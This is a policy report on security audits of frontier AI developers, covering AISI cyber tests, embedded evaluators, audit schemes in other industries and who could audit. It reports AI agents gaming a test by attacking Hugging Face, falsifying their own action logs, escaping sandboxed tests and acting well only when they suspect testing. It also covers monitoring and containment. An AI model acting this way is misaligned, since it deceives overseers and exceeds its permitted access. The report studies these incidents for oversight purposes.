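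AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which Ball and Frazier say would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI published the results on its website.

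AISI tested a newer version of Mythos a month later. It completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be chance. The success on the second is better evidence of improvement. But the April simulations had no defenders or security monitoring, so the results do not show that Mythos could have broken into a well-guarded company.

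None of this shows how well Anthropic guards Mythos, because AISI would have got the same scores however securely Anthropic stored the weights. An auditor can still use the scores to choose a security standard, since a thief gains more from stealing a model that can take over a network.

That choice of standard can quickly go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer that picked a security level for its best model in January might need a higher one for a successor trained by summer.

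### What could METR and Redwood see after the Hugging Face attack?

METR and Redwood Research had better access to a developer's internal records than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI invited three researchers from the two groups for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of records because they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

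The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. They had AI agents do much of the reading, but described these agents as often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

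One evaluation found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of transcripts. A containment auditor who relied on such transcripts could be misled about what the agents had done, even if the company was completely honest. The auditor should compare the transcripts with logs from equipment that the agents can't alter.

The investigation was narrow. Although Fortune (2026) and other outlets gave the period it covered as 7–13 July, METR reported that the period began on 26 June. That would include the decision of 27 June, but almost every transcript the researchers reviewed was from 7 July or later. The investigation also excluded the subjects an auditor would have started with: the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for repairs.

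OpenAI also used its right to redact the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what the report points out. But they acknowledge that their drafting was influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A compulsory audit would reduce this pressure because the company could not skip the next one, though it might still choose a friendlier auditor.

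To investigate such an incident thoroughly, METR wants to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not let the researchers run the main model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI separately hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings of OpenAI's own inquiry. METR and Redwood studied why the agents behaved as they did, while CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on what had happened and how to prevent it. A security audit would give one team the evidence about both the agents and the infrastructure.

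### What have embedded evaluators been allowed to do?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can watch people make decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive promised the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. However, an open letter from evaluators had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

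Anthropic added METR to its independent evaluators in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator on the top tier.

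OpenAI named four evaluators in November. The table lists their assignments beside METR's at Anthropic. The details of the OpenAI assignments come from the evaluators' announcements and from the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; publishes without approval, but Anthropic can remove limited categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture |
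| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
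| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; a second test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its access "scoped". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee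 who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Pre-approved lists would cause serious problems in a security audit. For example, Alder, the invented developer, could have left the two weekend engineers who admitted ignoring the alarm off such a list.

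Apollo is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Alder's auditor could satisfy that rule by running the dummy transfer and timing the response. The auditor would find it much harder to independently prove an engineer's account that a manager had told the staff to ignore the alarm.

Relations between OpenAI and the evaluators were already tense. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who fear dismissal will tell an evaluator less, so a law that gives auditors the right to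 interview staff would also need to protect the staff who answer.

Even the best of these arrangements is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its scheme to permanent bank supervision, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners. METR's six people could do useful work on a few questions, but they couldn't also inspect several data centres, sample access records and test the network.

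### The practices side by side

The last row of the table describes a strong compulsory audit that combines the best features of the laws and bills so far. The audit that Illinois requires from 2028 would be weaker, mainly in its standard and in the auditor's right to test systems.

| Practice | Object | Criterion | Access | Independence | Frequency | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
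| Red-teaming a model | Harmful answers and dangerous skills | Often the developer's own | What the developer grants | Employees or contractors | Mostly around new models | List of weaknesses, often private | Developer decides what to fix |
| Bug bounty | Systems that outsiders can reach | Developer's rules on which flaws count | Public systems | Outsiders search; developer judges their reports | Continuous | Reports of single flaws | Repair and a reward |
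| CAISI and UK AISI tests | Mainly dangerous capabilities | The government's own tests | Models before release, often with fewer safeguards | Government bodies | New models, by agreement | Scores, sometimes public | No automatic penalty |
| Outside evaluations and reviews | Models' behaviour, or a developer's case that risk is low | Evaluator's questions or developer's claims | Models, and sometimes documents and staff | Outside body; developer controls access | New models or risk reports | Report, often with redactions | Publicity |
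| SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security within a chosen boundary | Published criteria | Policies, records and staff inside the boundary | Outside firm that the company pays | Usually yearly | Report for customers or a certificate | A customer may refuse to buy |
| Embedded evaluators | Models and practices during development | Agreed questions or claims | Some internal tools, records and staff | Outside body; company sets the terms | Weeks, months or ongoing | Public reports with redactions | Publicity and advice |
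| Strong compulsory audit | Protection of weights, data and systems across the company | Legal minimum as well as the company's promises | All relevant records, staff and systems | Outside auditor under legal rules | Yearly, and after major changes | Opinion for the regulator; public summary | Penalties or an order to fix the problem |

### Who would find what?

If Alder used all of these practices in the same year, its security auditor could easily miss three problems that the others found. A bounty hunter might find a flaw in the customer login page within days, long before the auditor arrived. The red team might find that customers could trick the model into explaining how to make a poison. Apollo's researchers might read the model's reasoning and notice that it behaved well only when that reasoning mentioned a possible test.

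The auditor has a better chance of finding the unlimited backup connection because they map the whole network. An assessor for a security certificate could find it only if Alder had put that building inside the assessment boundary. Model evaluators would have no reason to look for it.

Penetration tests are part of both ordinary security work and a good audit. An auditor and the assessor for a SOC 2 Type 2 report could also sample the same records of approvals for access to the weights. Alder's auditor could save time by using the assessor's results, after checking which systems and dates they covered.

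METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's agent monitoring comes especially close to an audit. An auditor would run much the same test, then judge whether the monitoring met a standard. A law could let the auditor rely on such tests for the containment part of an audit if they were recent and the company had not chosen which agents the testers could examine.

### When the tests themselves cause break-ins

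Outside testing has itself caused security incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in tests by two outside organisations. One of them, Irregular, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake connected them. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular stopped the tests and found no sign that the damage went beyond that site's own data.

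The other tester was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given the models internet access to make the conditions realistic but had not told them clearly how they could use it. AISI identified 19 cases in which models did things outside the exercise, two by OpenAI's model and the rest by another developer's. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI six days later.

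Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, had similar problems. Irregular reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same test environment. Anthropic's Claude models had got out of cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and METR began to investigate.

Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves because they may hold keys to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from a server that a METR researcher had set up privately and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses models heavily and the credits were free. The key gave access only to public models.

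In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a bug in those systems could in principle have exposed some sensitive results. METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained any. METR has a SOC 2 Type 1 certificate, which covers its controls on a single date, so it wouldn't reveal that a researcher later put a key on a private server.

A security audit that covered only the developer's own systems would therefore miss some of the places where its models run. The auditor should ask for a list of every outside organisation with special access, and check which safeguards the developer has switched off for each, who watches the tests and how soon the tester has to report a problem. OpenAI has promised to review most of these points itself. The evaluators also need to be checked, and so would the auditors, who might hold an even fuller account of a company's weaknesses.

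### Is present practice already enough?

A developer could argue that a compulsory audit would duplicate existing work. Security firms already assess its ordinary defences, governments test its models for dangerous skills, and embedded evaluators are starting to examine how it develops them. METR, for example, tested agent monitoring at two leading developers in 2026. On this view, a government should let these practices mature before requiring an audit as well.

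The summer's events are strong evidence against this. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and less than two weeks later OpenAI was running that model in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR's evaluation was not at fault, since it covered the model and not the isolation of OpenAI's test network. The model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about testing only the finished version of a model.

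ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not yet tested that figure. A developer with no such incidents could still have poorly guarded weights, and of these practices only security certificates and penetration tests would be likely to reveal the problem. Both depend on the company to choose a broad enough scope, and the public seldom sees the results.

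### Is it only for show?

The opposite criticism is that outside evaluation mainly improves the companies' image. The companies decide what evaluators may see, and they have often controlled what evaluators may say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

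Companies seem to want more than good publicity from outside evaluations, since they have let outsiders attack their safeguards and describe what they found. METR and Redwood publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic also found new weaknesses. The 26-page report stayed private, but METR (2026) published more detailed findings two months later.

The criticism is more convincing about what remains untested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. A developer can give evaluators extensive access to its models' reasoning but none to its data centre, and someone who reads only the published findings may not notice the omission.

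Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. The six-week exercise will end in January 2027 at the earliest. The list of declined requests will be better evidence than the announcement of how seriously OpenAI takes the exercise.

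## What have compulsory security audits achieved in other industries?

In several American industries, outside security checks have found that companies lacked protections they were supposed to have. The evidence that these checks prevented break-ins is much weaker. Since 2023, the US government has ended, suspended or cut back outside checks in chemicals, defence contracting and nuclear power.

### How did RAND compare the industries?

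Mitch and colleagues studied US schemes that make private organisations adopt common security standards. They chose schemes that differed in who runs them, whether taking part is compulsory, and what they protect. They count seven schemes, although one of their tables lists eight: chemical sites, the electric grid, nuclear plants, contractors with classified information, defence contractors with other sensitive information, cloud services for federal agencies, health data and payment cards.

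The 17 interviews, held in early 2025, mainly covered which security controls AI companies find hardest to adopt and how the government could help. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office. The comparison of industries therefore rests mostly on documents, including reports by government inspectors. Mitch and colleagues looked almost entirely at the United States. They warn that political bargaining shaped each scheme, so they don't recommend copying any of them.

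They conclude that a scheme needs four elements, and that companies comply less when any of them is weak:

- **Institutional capacity:** legal powers, money and expert staff.
- **Requirements:** a clear statement of what companies must protect, and how well.
- **Verification:** audits, reports, automatic scans or other ways to check.
- **Enforcement:** penalties, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity.

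### Nuclear plants and staged attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and inspects their security itself. In its most demanding test, a mock terrorist team attacks a plant and the guards try to stop it. Congress required these exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and every operating reactor has had one every three years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). The exercises are part of a wider programme, and NRC (2024) counted 184 security inspections in 2023 at power plants and at the fuel facilities with the most sensitive nuclear material.

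Most audits check whether a company has the right protections, but a mock attack also tests whether they work. POWER's *security force* reports that guards failed to protect their assigned targets in one of 23 exercises in 2014. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true failure rate were 19%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing at most one failure in 23 exercises.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a nuclear plant that breaks the rules, and can suspend or revoke the licence the plant needs to operate. The NRC also posts violations on its website.

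Computer security has been harder to inspect. A federal rule requires nuclear plants to provide "high assurance" that their digital systems are adequately protected against cyberattacks, and the NRC has completed two rounds of inspections since 2022. In June 2026, the NRC's inspector general made nine recommendations to make these inspections more effective, consistent and efficient (NRC OIG, 2026).

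On 3 April 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to change its security inspections and spend about half as much on them. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* explains that inspectors should judge a plant's security as a whole instead of checking separate requirements one by one. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC will phase out the mock attacks that the agency leads. Plants may stay just as secure without these exercises, but the public would lose some of the best evidence of whether the plants are secure.

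### Chemical sites and an expired law

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites with large enough amounts of dangerous chemicals to meet 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling who could enter. Each site's managers wrote their own plan for meeting the goals, with help from Department of Homeland Security inspectors. A site that fell short usually had to agree on repairs and deadlines.

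The programme became outdated despite its flexible goals. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. Some sites considered the guidance irrelevant to them.

In 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. The department could no longer enforce the standards, so companies could choose whether to keep their fences and guards.

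### Health data and too few inspectors

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires more than a million American health organisations to protect patients' records. In the early years of enforcement, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, and usually audited them only after a complaint or a breach. When it began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found that violations were widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

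The department never had enough staff to repeat this across the industry. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30%, at one point to 60, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. If 60 investigators each audited 20 organisations a year, they would need more than 800 years to audit a million. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found the audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

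An organisation that fails usually has to carry out a repair plan. Serious cases can lead to fines or, for wilful violations, prison. The department also runs a public website, widely known as the "wall of shame", that lists every breach affecting more than 500 people.

### Defence contractors and the Pentagon's certification

Defence contractors used to report their own compliance with the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that many required controls were missing or inconsistent. Some contractors didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others protected sensitive government information poorly or were slow to deal with software flaws.

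The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many contractors. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* describes the programme's many delays. The table also includes later events reported in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* and Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

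| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Pentagon introduces CMMC, with five levels and outside assessments across the industry |
| November 2021 | After a review, it cuts the levels to three and lets many more contractors assess themselves |
| 10 November 2025 | The first phase begins, with self-assessments only |
| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends the second phase, which would have required outside certification for many contracts from 10 November |
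| 3 September 2026 | A memo tells contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments |
| October 2026 | A task force outlines short- and medium-term reforms |
| 18 November 2026 | Small contractors describe their costs to a House subcommittee |

Six years after its introduction, CMMC still doesn't require most contractors to hire an outside assessor. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described it as a change from self-attestation to independent checks, but the suspension has largely reversed that change.

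The Pentagon's main reason was cost. It argued that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs needed to pass. He wanted the Pentagon to keep its standards but mark more clearly which information needed protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay.

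The programme also had too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who thought the programme needed thousands, when it had around 100. GAO recommended that the Pentagon identify outside factors that could seriously affect the programme and plan for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses during its review, and that over half supported the pause. The respondents were contractors who would have to pay for certification, so their answers are better evidence of the burden than of whether the assessments worked. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the programme should adapt faster as the threat changes and rely less on assessments made at a single point in time.

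In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the main contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin, the firm behind the survey, sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the results.

Without outside assessors, the main threat to a careless contractor is a lawsuit for false claims to the government. Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that this threat has grown because the Pentagon now relies on contractors' own scores. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle such a case. The Department of Justice alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they lacked required security plans for long periods, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored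 sensitive documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met federal standards. The department did not allege that anyone stole the documents, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

A penalty of that size should make other contractors more careful about what they sign. But the alleged violations went on for more than six years, and a thief could have exploited them during that time.

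### Do audits prevent breaches?

Most of the results that Mitch and colleagues report concern compliance, because there is little public data on security itself. The health and defence audits are strong evidence that self-assessments hide failures. A contractor that adopts multifactor authentication after an audit will probably have fewer break-ins, but these audits didn't measure that.

Counting breaches before and after an audit can mislead. A company that installs better monitoring because of an audit may report more breaches than before because it notices more of them. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones can also mislead. If careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, certified companies will have fewer breaches even if the certificate makes no difference.

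The health department has chosen some organisations for audit at random, which could avoid the second problem. Researchers could compare later breaches at the organisations it audited with those at the organisations it did not. But they would need a large sample. Suppose 2% of organisations have a serious breach each year and an audit halves the risk. Among 200 audited organisations, researchers would expect two breaches a year instead of four, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. A similar study of AI developers would not work, because there are too few of them and a theft of model weights might never be discovered.

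Some companies have passed a payment card industry assessment and suffered a breach anyway. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Target later said that its security staff had seen signs of the intrusion but decided that immediate follow-up wasn't needed. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision after the alert of 27 June 2026. Heartland Payment Systems, which processes card payments, had also passed an assessment before it disclosed a huge theft of card data in January 2009. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies.

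Companies sometimes stop complying with the card standard soon after their assessment, which is a good reason to check more often. Defenders of the standard can use this to explain a breach. But if they count every breach as proof that the company wasn't complying, no breach could ever show that the standard was too weak.

Sometimes the check itself is poor. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests of the card industry's automatic security scanners. Some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A developer's customers could be similarly misled if its auditor relied on an untested tool.

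### Do audits become checklists?

One cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the checklist has made them secure. The rules may also be wrong for a particular site, and the researchers give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose a large part of an open campus, when better locks on that building would protect the chemicals more effectively.

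A language model developer could also meet a list of security requirements without becoming more secure. If the list requires two managers to approve access to the weights, the second might approve every request without reading it. The records would show full compliance, but an outsider who had taken over one engineer's account would get the weights as easily as before.

But a list is useful for basic protections that every company should have. The defence contractors without multifactor authentication could have turned it on without a more creative security strategy. A security manager who worked under the rules for classified information told the researchers that the rules were easier to understand and follow because they were precise.

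Flexible goals let companies avoid rules that don't suit them, but auditors have to use more judgement. The company also needs staff who can assess its risks, which many small health providers lacked. The NRC's new approach to plant security will require inspectors to make broader judgements with about half the resources. That seems optimistic, because judging a whole security system usually takes more time and skill than checking a list.

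Critics also worry that a certificate gives false comfort. Target, for example, had been certified before its breach. But abolishing certificates wouldn't remove the problem. Before the 2019 audit, the Pentagon relied on contractors' own statements, some of which were wrong. An auditor can reduce false comfort by staging mock attacks, as the NRC does, and by reporting the results even when the paperwork is in order.

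### What are RAND's four options for AI?

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to outline four ways to improve security at AI developers. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, since nobody has tried any of the options in this industry for long enough to measure the results.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, and officials inspect them | High | High | High |
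| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside assessment before federal agencies use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers sets standards for its members, and outside auditors check them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own protections; the government offers intelligence, security tests and help with vetting staff | Low | Low | Low |

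Under the government-enforced option, a developer that failed an audit would first get a repair plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical weakness and 90 days for a moderate one. If it didn't comply, the regulator could fine it, publish the failure, or stop it from training or releasing models. In the study's example, fines for the worst failures start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to 2% of the company's annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach the $400 million limit after 78 days.

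The study would set its basic controls at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and its more demanding goals at SL3 and SL4. Neither level is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Despite the high security rating, a developer could follow all the rules and still lose its weights to such an operation.

The authorisation option would extend FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with applications, and some agencies have used unapproved services while they waited. An AI version would cover far fewer companies, but agencies in a hurry to use a new model might still be tempted to use it before it was approved. The White House would create the scheme through purchasing rules, so a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. The Pentagon has just shown with CMMC how quickly this can happen,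 and its planned AI security framework under section 1513 could lose outside assessments in the same way.

The electricity industry tried something close to the certification option. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada, the industry created a body to promote voluntary reliability standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI developers face stronger competition than a local electricity company, so they may be even less willing to follow voluntary standards.

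Under self-regulation, developers could still invite government testers, who already look for weaknesses in defence contractors' systems free of charge. But the developers would decide whether to fix what the testers found.

### What carries over to a few AI developers?

The worst problem in health care, that sixty inspectors can't oversee a million organisations, wouldn't arise with the small number of frontier developers. Sixty inspectors would be enough for six to work full-time on each of ten developers. Cost is also less of an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate confidence in its conclusions might cost $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The complaints of five-person defence contractors are therefore a good reason to exempt small companies,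 but not OpenAI or Google.

The older timetables would not suit AI developers, which change far more in three years than a nuclear plant does. The decade-old guidance for chemical sites shows that setting goals isn't enough if nobody updates the advice on how to meet them. A law on AI security could require the regulator to review its standards every year.

Nuclear security is a useful model for defending against capable attackers, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what kind of attack a plant must withstand and then stages one. A regulator could do the same for AI with government testers. But a nuclear exercise shows clearly whether the mock attackers reached the reactor, and everyone at the plant would notice a real attack. A foreign intelligence service would try to copy a model's weights undetected, so years without a known theft would be poor evidence that the protections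 worked.

The rules for contractors with classified information come closer to that problem, since foreign spies are an obvious threat to these contractors. The rules set detailed procedures, and someone who deliberately leaks secrets can go to prison. However, they bind only companies that want government work, and an AI developer with millions of private customers could do without it.

Any audit scheme also has to survive changes of government and complaints about cost. Chemical inspections ended because their legal authority expired, and a Pentagon memo was enough to remove outside assessments from defence contracts. Congress could make AI audits more durable by requiring them in a law with no expiry date and funding inspectors through fees on developers, so that the regulator relied less on annual budgets.

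## Who would carry out the audits, and who would check the auditors?

No existing type of organisation has everything needed to audit a frontier developer's security. Accounting and security firms know how to test a company's defences, non-profit evaluators understand frontier models, and governments have the intelligence about foreign attackers. An auditor learns exactly where the company is weak. Under most of the laws and bills so far, the company would choose and pay its auditor.

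### Four candidates

The comparison below is rough because members of each group differ a great deal. The staffing figures come from Brundage and colleagues, who described the field as of December 2025.

| Candidate | Expertise | Knowledge of state attackers | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Strong on foreign hackers and weapons; short of frontier AI specialists | Can read classified intelligence | No fee from the developer, but politicians can interfere | Over 100 technical staff at UK AISI; far smaller resources at CAISI |
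| Licensed private organisations | Whatever the licence demands | Only if the government clears their staff | Developer usually chooses and pays, but the licence is at stake | California has until 2028 to publish its criteria |
| Accounting and security firms | Long experience of audits and penetration tests; less of protecting model weights | Some staff may have clearances from other work | Many other clients, but may also sell the developer advice | Large, established market |
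| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on models and agents; less experience of buildings and staff vetting | Would mostly need new clearances | Often rely on donations, and on developers for access | 21–50 staff at METR; 15–20 at Apollo Research |

Conventional security checks, such as penetration tests and SOC 2 reports, are mature, and some leading developers already buy them. Brundage and colleagues found much less experience with assessing protections for model weights or with attacks specific to machine learning. A team for Alder, the invented developer, could therefore combine a security firm that maps the network with evaluators who test whether agents can escape. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Otherwise, each specialist might assume that another had checked the areas where their work overlaps.

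Government inspectors can draw on classified intelligence that private firms can't easily get. An inspector with a security clearance might know that a foreign intelligence service had found a way into the login software Alder uses, and would test that software first. But Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use such intelligence in AI evaluation don't yet exist in usable form. Giving private auditors clearances would only partly solve the problem, because an auditor who knew about the flaw couldn't explain it to Alder's executives unless they had clearances too.

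### How many could do the work now?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, wrote that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist workforce was probably a few hundred full-time employees. Eight organisations, all in the United States and the United Kingdom, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards.

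If ten developers each needed twelve auditors for six months, the audits would take a year's work from 60 people. METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 employees, most of whom would be better at studying models than at inspecting data centres. Ordinary security firms could fill much of the gap if the audits covered only security, but they would be less help if the audits also covered misuse and the behaviour of models.

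The six companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA (2026). Two of them have named outside evaluators. OpenAI says its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Anthropic has brought in METR and the consultancy Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, so one firm could learn the secrets of several competitors.

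The evaluators' published assignments concentrate on models and their safeguards, and the accord doesn't require anyone to check who can copy the weights.

### When the company chooses and pays

Auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to please the client. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $1 million a year and usually keeps the same one for ten years. An auditor who writes a harsh first report risks losing $9 million in future income, but a lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless somebody later discovers what it missed.

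Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They also say that financial audits turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. They attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Because these are all famous failures, they show that the danger is real but not how often a paid auditor is too lenient with a client.

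Weak security is easier to hide than false accounts. A company that invents profits eventually runs out of cash, and people learn that its auditor was wrong. Someone who copies Alder's weights may leave no trace, so an auditor could approve poor defences for years and keep a good reputation.

Working without pay removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. A non-profit evaluator still needs the developer's permission for its next project, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can discourage findings that might lose it access. It also needs funding from somewhere else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

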